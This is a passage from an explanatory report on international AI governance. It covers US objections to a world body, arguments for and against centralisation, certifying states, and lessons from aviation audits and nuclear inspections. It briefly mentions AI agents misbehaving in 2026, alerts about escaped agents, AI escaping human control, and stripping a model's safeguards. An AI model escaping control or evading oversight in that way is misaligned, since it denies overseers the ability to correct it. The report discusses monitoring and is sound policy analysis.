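The drawback of a network is that no institution has the job of closing the gaps. When OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in May 2026, no international body had a clear right to hear about it. Overlapping bodies also take up more staff time. If following one body properly takes two officials, a ministry with six AI specialists can follow three bodies and has nobody left for domestic work. Companies and rich states can follow them all, so a network may favour them even more than a world body would.

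### Washington's objection

The US government opposes a central authority on principle. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected that some international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take control of AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from the technology's benefits. That month, the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

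On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. Most deal with matters such as climate, development and culture. The list does not include the ITU, the OECD, the aviation agency ICAO or the IAEA, and American experts remain free to work in ISO and IEC. The withdrawal most relevant to threat monitoring is from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences, including computer emergency teams. The United States also left the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which studies dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Its exit from the World Health Organization, a separate decision that took effect on 22 January, could slow the exchange of information if someone used AI to help make a pathogen.

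The January order therefore does little direct damage to technical standards, but it does more harm to countries with weak observing capacity, which lose American money and expertise.

The objection has some force, because American companies make many of the most capable models and would bear much of the burden of a world body's rules, while governments that use AI to watch dissidents would get to vote on those rules. But the administration still accepts some cooperation. It stayed in the Network, supplied much of its testing guidance and agreed to an incident channel with China. Trump also told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The American position rules out a powerful world body for now, but it still allows for standards, joint testing and warnings.

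### Six tests of centralisation

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one central organisation with many separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), before most of these institutions existed. They drew on the history of other international regimes, such as those for trade and the environment.

**Political power** is a reason to prefer a central body, which can influence states and other institutions more than a scattered group can. The WTO has had much more influence over governments than the UN's environment programme, partly because it can authorise trade penalties. However, a central body has only the power its members grant it, and WAICO's members have granted it little so far.

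**Efficiency and participation** also favour centralisation. One set of meetings costs less than nine, which matters most to the ministry with six specialists.

A single world body can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round of global trade talks in about seven months, while the Uruguay Round, with 123 countries, took seven and a half years. A central body can also become outdated, or a powerful interest can capture it, and then there may be no other institution to turn to.

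The **trade-off between breadth and depth** is another argument against a single world body. Suppose 40 governments would accept inspections of their data centres and 190 would accept a yearly written report. A body that includes all 190 would have to settle for the reports. The Paris Agreement on climate change won nearly universal membership partly by letting each country set its own target.

**Forum shopping**, in which states take an issue to whichever body will give them the result they want, can be an argument for or against a single world body. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a UN agency to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules. A single body would make such moves harder. But supporters of a ban on landmines succeeded in 1997 only because they left deadlocked UN talks and negotiated elsewhere.

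**Policy coordination** also depends on how institutions are designed. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals that spare the ozone but warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. A body responsible for both problems might have acted sooner, although separate bodies can also learn to coordinate. In a small example from AI, the European Commission has tried to match its incident guidance to the OECD's framework.

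Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and advised watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves. Six years later, some definitions are converging, but the failure to pass on early signs of danger in 2026 suggests that the bodies have not yet organised themselves for threat monitoring.

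### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to combine a world body with national control in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes those standards into its own law and regulates the companies on its territory.
3. An International AI Organization checks whether the state's laws and regulators meet the standards and, if so, certifies the state.
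4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.

Under this plan, a company answers only to its own government, so foreign officials do not have to read its code. That should make the plan easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than direct inspection. The international body also does not need to hire enough experts to examine every developer.

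The penalty works only if certified states buy enough of a country's exports. Suppose a country earns 10 a year from exports made with AI's help, and proper regulation would cost it 2. If certified states buy 60% of those exports, the country loses 6 by staying out, so it will want the certificate. If the United States and China stay out and certified states buy only 15%, it loses 1.5, so it is better off without one.

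Enforcement is harder, because a customs officer can test a toy for lead but cannot tell from a car part whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Certified states would have to rely on supply-chain records, which exporters could falsify. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to models that armies build for themselves.

The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models that Trager and colleagues use, shows that markets can impose a penalty. It is a club of about 40 members that also assesses non-members' anti-money-laundering rules, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. A similar penalty may be harder to apply to AI, because banks can identify a payment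 from a listed country much more easily than a buyer can identify a product of uncertified AI.

### What aviation audits achieved

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has 193 members and comes closest to jurisdictional certification in practice. It audits the governments that license pilots and approve airlines, not the airlines themselves. Auditors ask several hundred questions on matters such as legislation, licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

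The audits were voluntary and confidential when they began in the 1990s, and ICAO started publishing the results only in the 2000s. The world average score has been around 70%, below ICAO's target of 85% for every state by 2026. Publication seems to put pressure on governments. India's score rose from about 70% to 85.5% after a 2022 audit, and its government publicised the improvement.

Thailand's case shows what can follow a failed audit. After an audit in January 2015 found serious weaknesses in how Thailand approved airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In June, ICAO put a public red flag beside the country's name. In December, the United States lowered its own safety rating for Thailand, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October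 2017. The United States did not restore its rating until April 2025.

Other governments imposed the penalties, and ICAO itself did not ground any aircraft. Governments could do this because the aviation treaty obliges them to recognise another country's certificates only if that country's standards meet the international minimum. An aircraft also has to land somewhere, so the receiving country can refuse it. Governments have fewer ways to stop an AI model, which can reach users over the internet or as a downloaded file.

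A good national score does not guarantee a safe product, either. The United States has scored well above the world average, but its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI body that certified states could likewise approve a state whose regulator then clears an unsafe model. Its auditors would also have fewer agreed standards to check against, because nobody has yet agreed what test an advanced model must pass.

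### What nuclear inspectors missed

Belfield's international agency borrows from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Traditionally, a state declares its material, and inspectors measure it and compare the result with the records. If a plant received 100 kilograms of plutonium, shipped 60 and has only 32 left, inspectors know that 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

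This method could not find what a state had never declared. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and a UN resolution gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors had done what their agreement with Iraq required, but it gave them little chance to look beyond the declared material.

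In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to fix this. States that accept it declare far more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours', and can swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. But adopting the protocol is voluntary, and Iran applied it under a 2015 deal but stopped in 2021.

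An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. The largest sites would be hard to hide, since Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a stolen model or a smaller project to remove a model's safeguards. An inventory of model weights would not reveal a theft either, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

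| | Aviation | Nuclear energy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | A state's laws, inspectors and licences | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| Where a government can stop the danger | The airport | Suppliers and ports | Chip sales and data centres, but seldom a download |
| What happens to a state that fails | Other states restrict its airlines | The IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council | No international penalty |

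Sanctions for nuclear violations need the Security Council's agreement, and the United States and China can each veto them. The IAEA's ordinary inspections also do not cover the weapons of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

### Where the designs really differ

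The main disagreement is over **whether China and the United States must both take part**. A rule against releasing the weights of very dangerous models probably needs both, because a single country that ignores the rule defeats it. Either can join later in work on test methods and vocabularies. ICAO is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union joined only in 1970, 26 years after governments signed its founding treaty. When both countries take part, the subject has to be acceptable to each. The Asia Society thinks Beijing is unlikely to take up proposals about AI escaping human control, but may be open to cooperating against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

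The designs also differ in **how well they can keep secrets**. Sharing a secret with 192 other governments would almost certainly lead to a leak, even if each were fairly careful. But the IAEA, which has about 180 members, doesn't share everything its inspectors learn with them. Its staff hold the confidential data and report their conclusions to a board of 35 states. A universal AI body could do the same if governments trusted its staff and computers. Both would be obvious targets for spies, so states would probably still keep their most sensitive findings within a club.

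**Whether speed or legitimacy matters more** depends on the task. An alert about escaped agents has to arrive within hours, so one government should send it straight to another. Testing needs skill and frequent revision, which favours a small group. For summaries of evidence, legitimacy matters more, because a government will ignore a summary if it distrusts the people who wrote it. Open bodies are not always slower at such work. The UN panel published its preliminary report just over ten months after the General Assembly created it, while the ten-member Network took 20 months to issue its first guidance.

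Legitimacy matters most when a finding leads to a penalty. Thailand could not easily dismiss ICAO's red flag as a rival's trick, because Thailand was a member and had a say in ICAO's standards. If a club of rich countries blocked imports from a state that had no part in writing the rules, that state could plausibly call the measure protectionism, and other governments might help it get around the ban.
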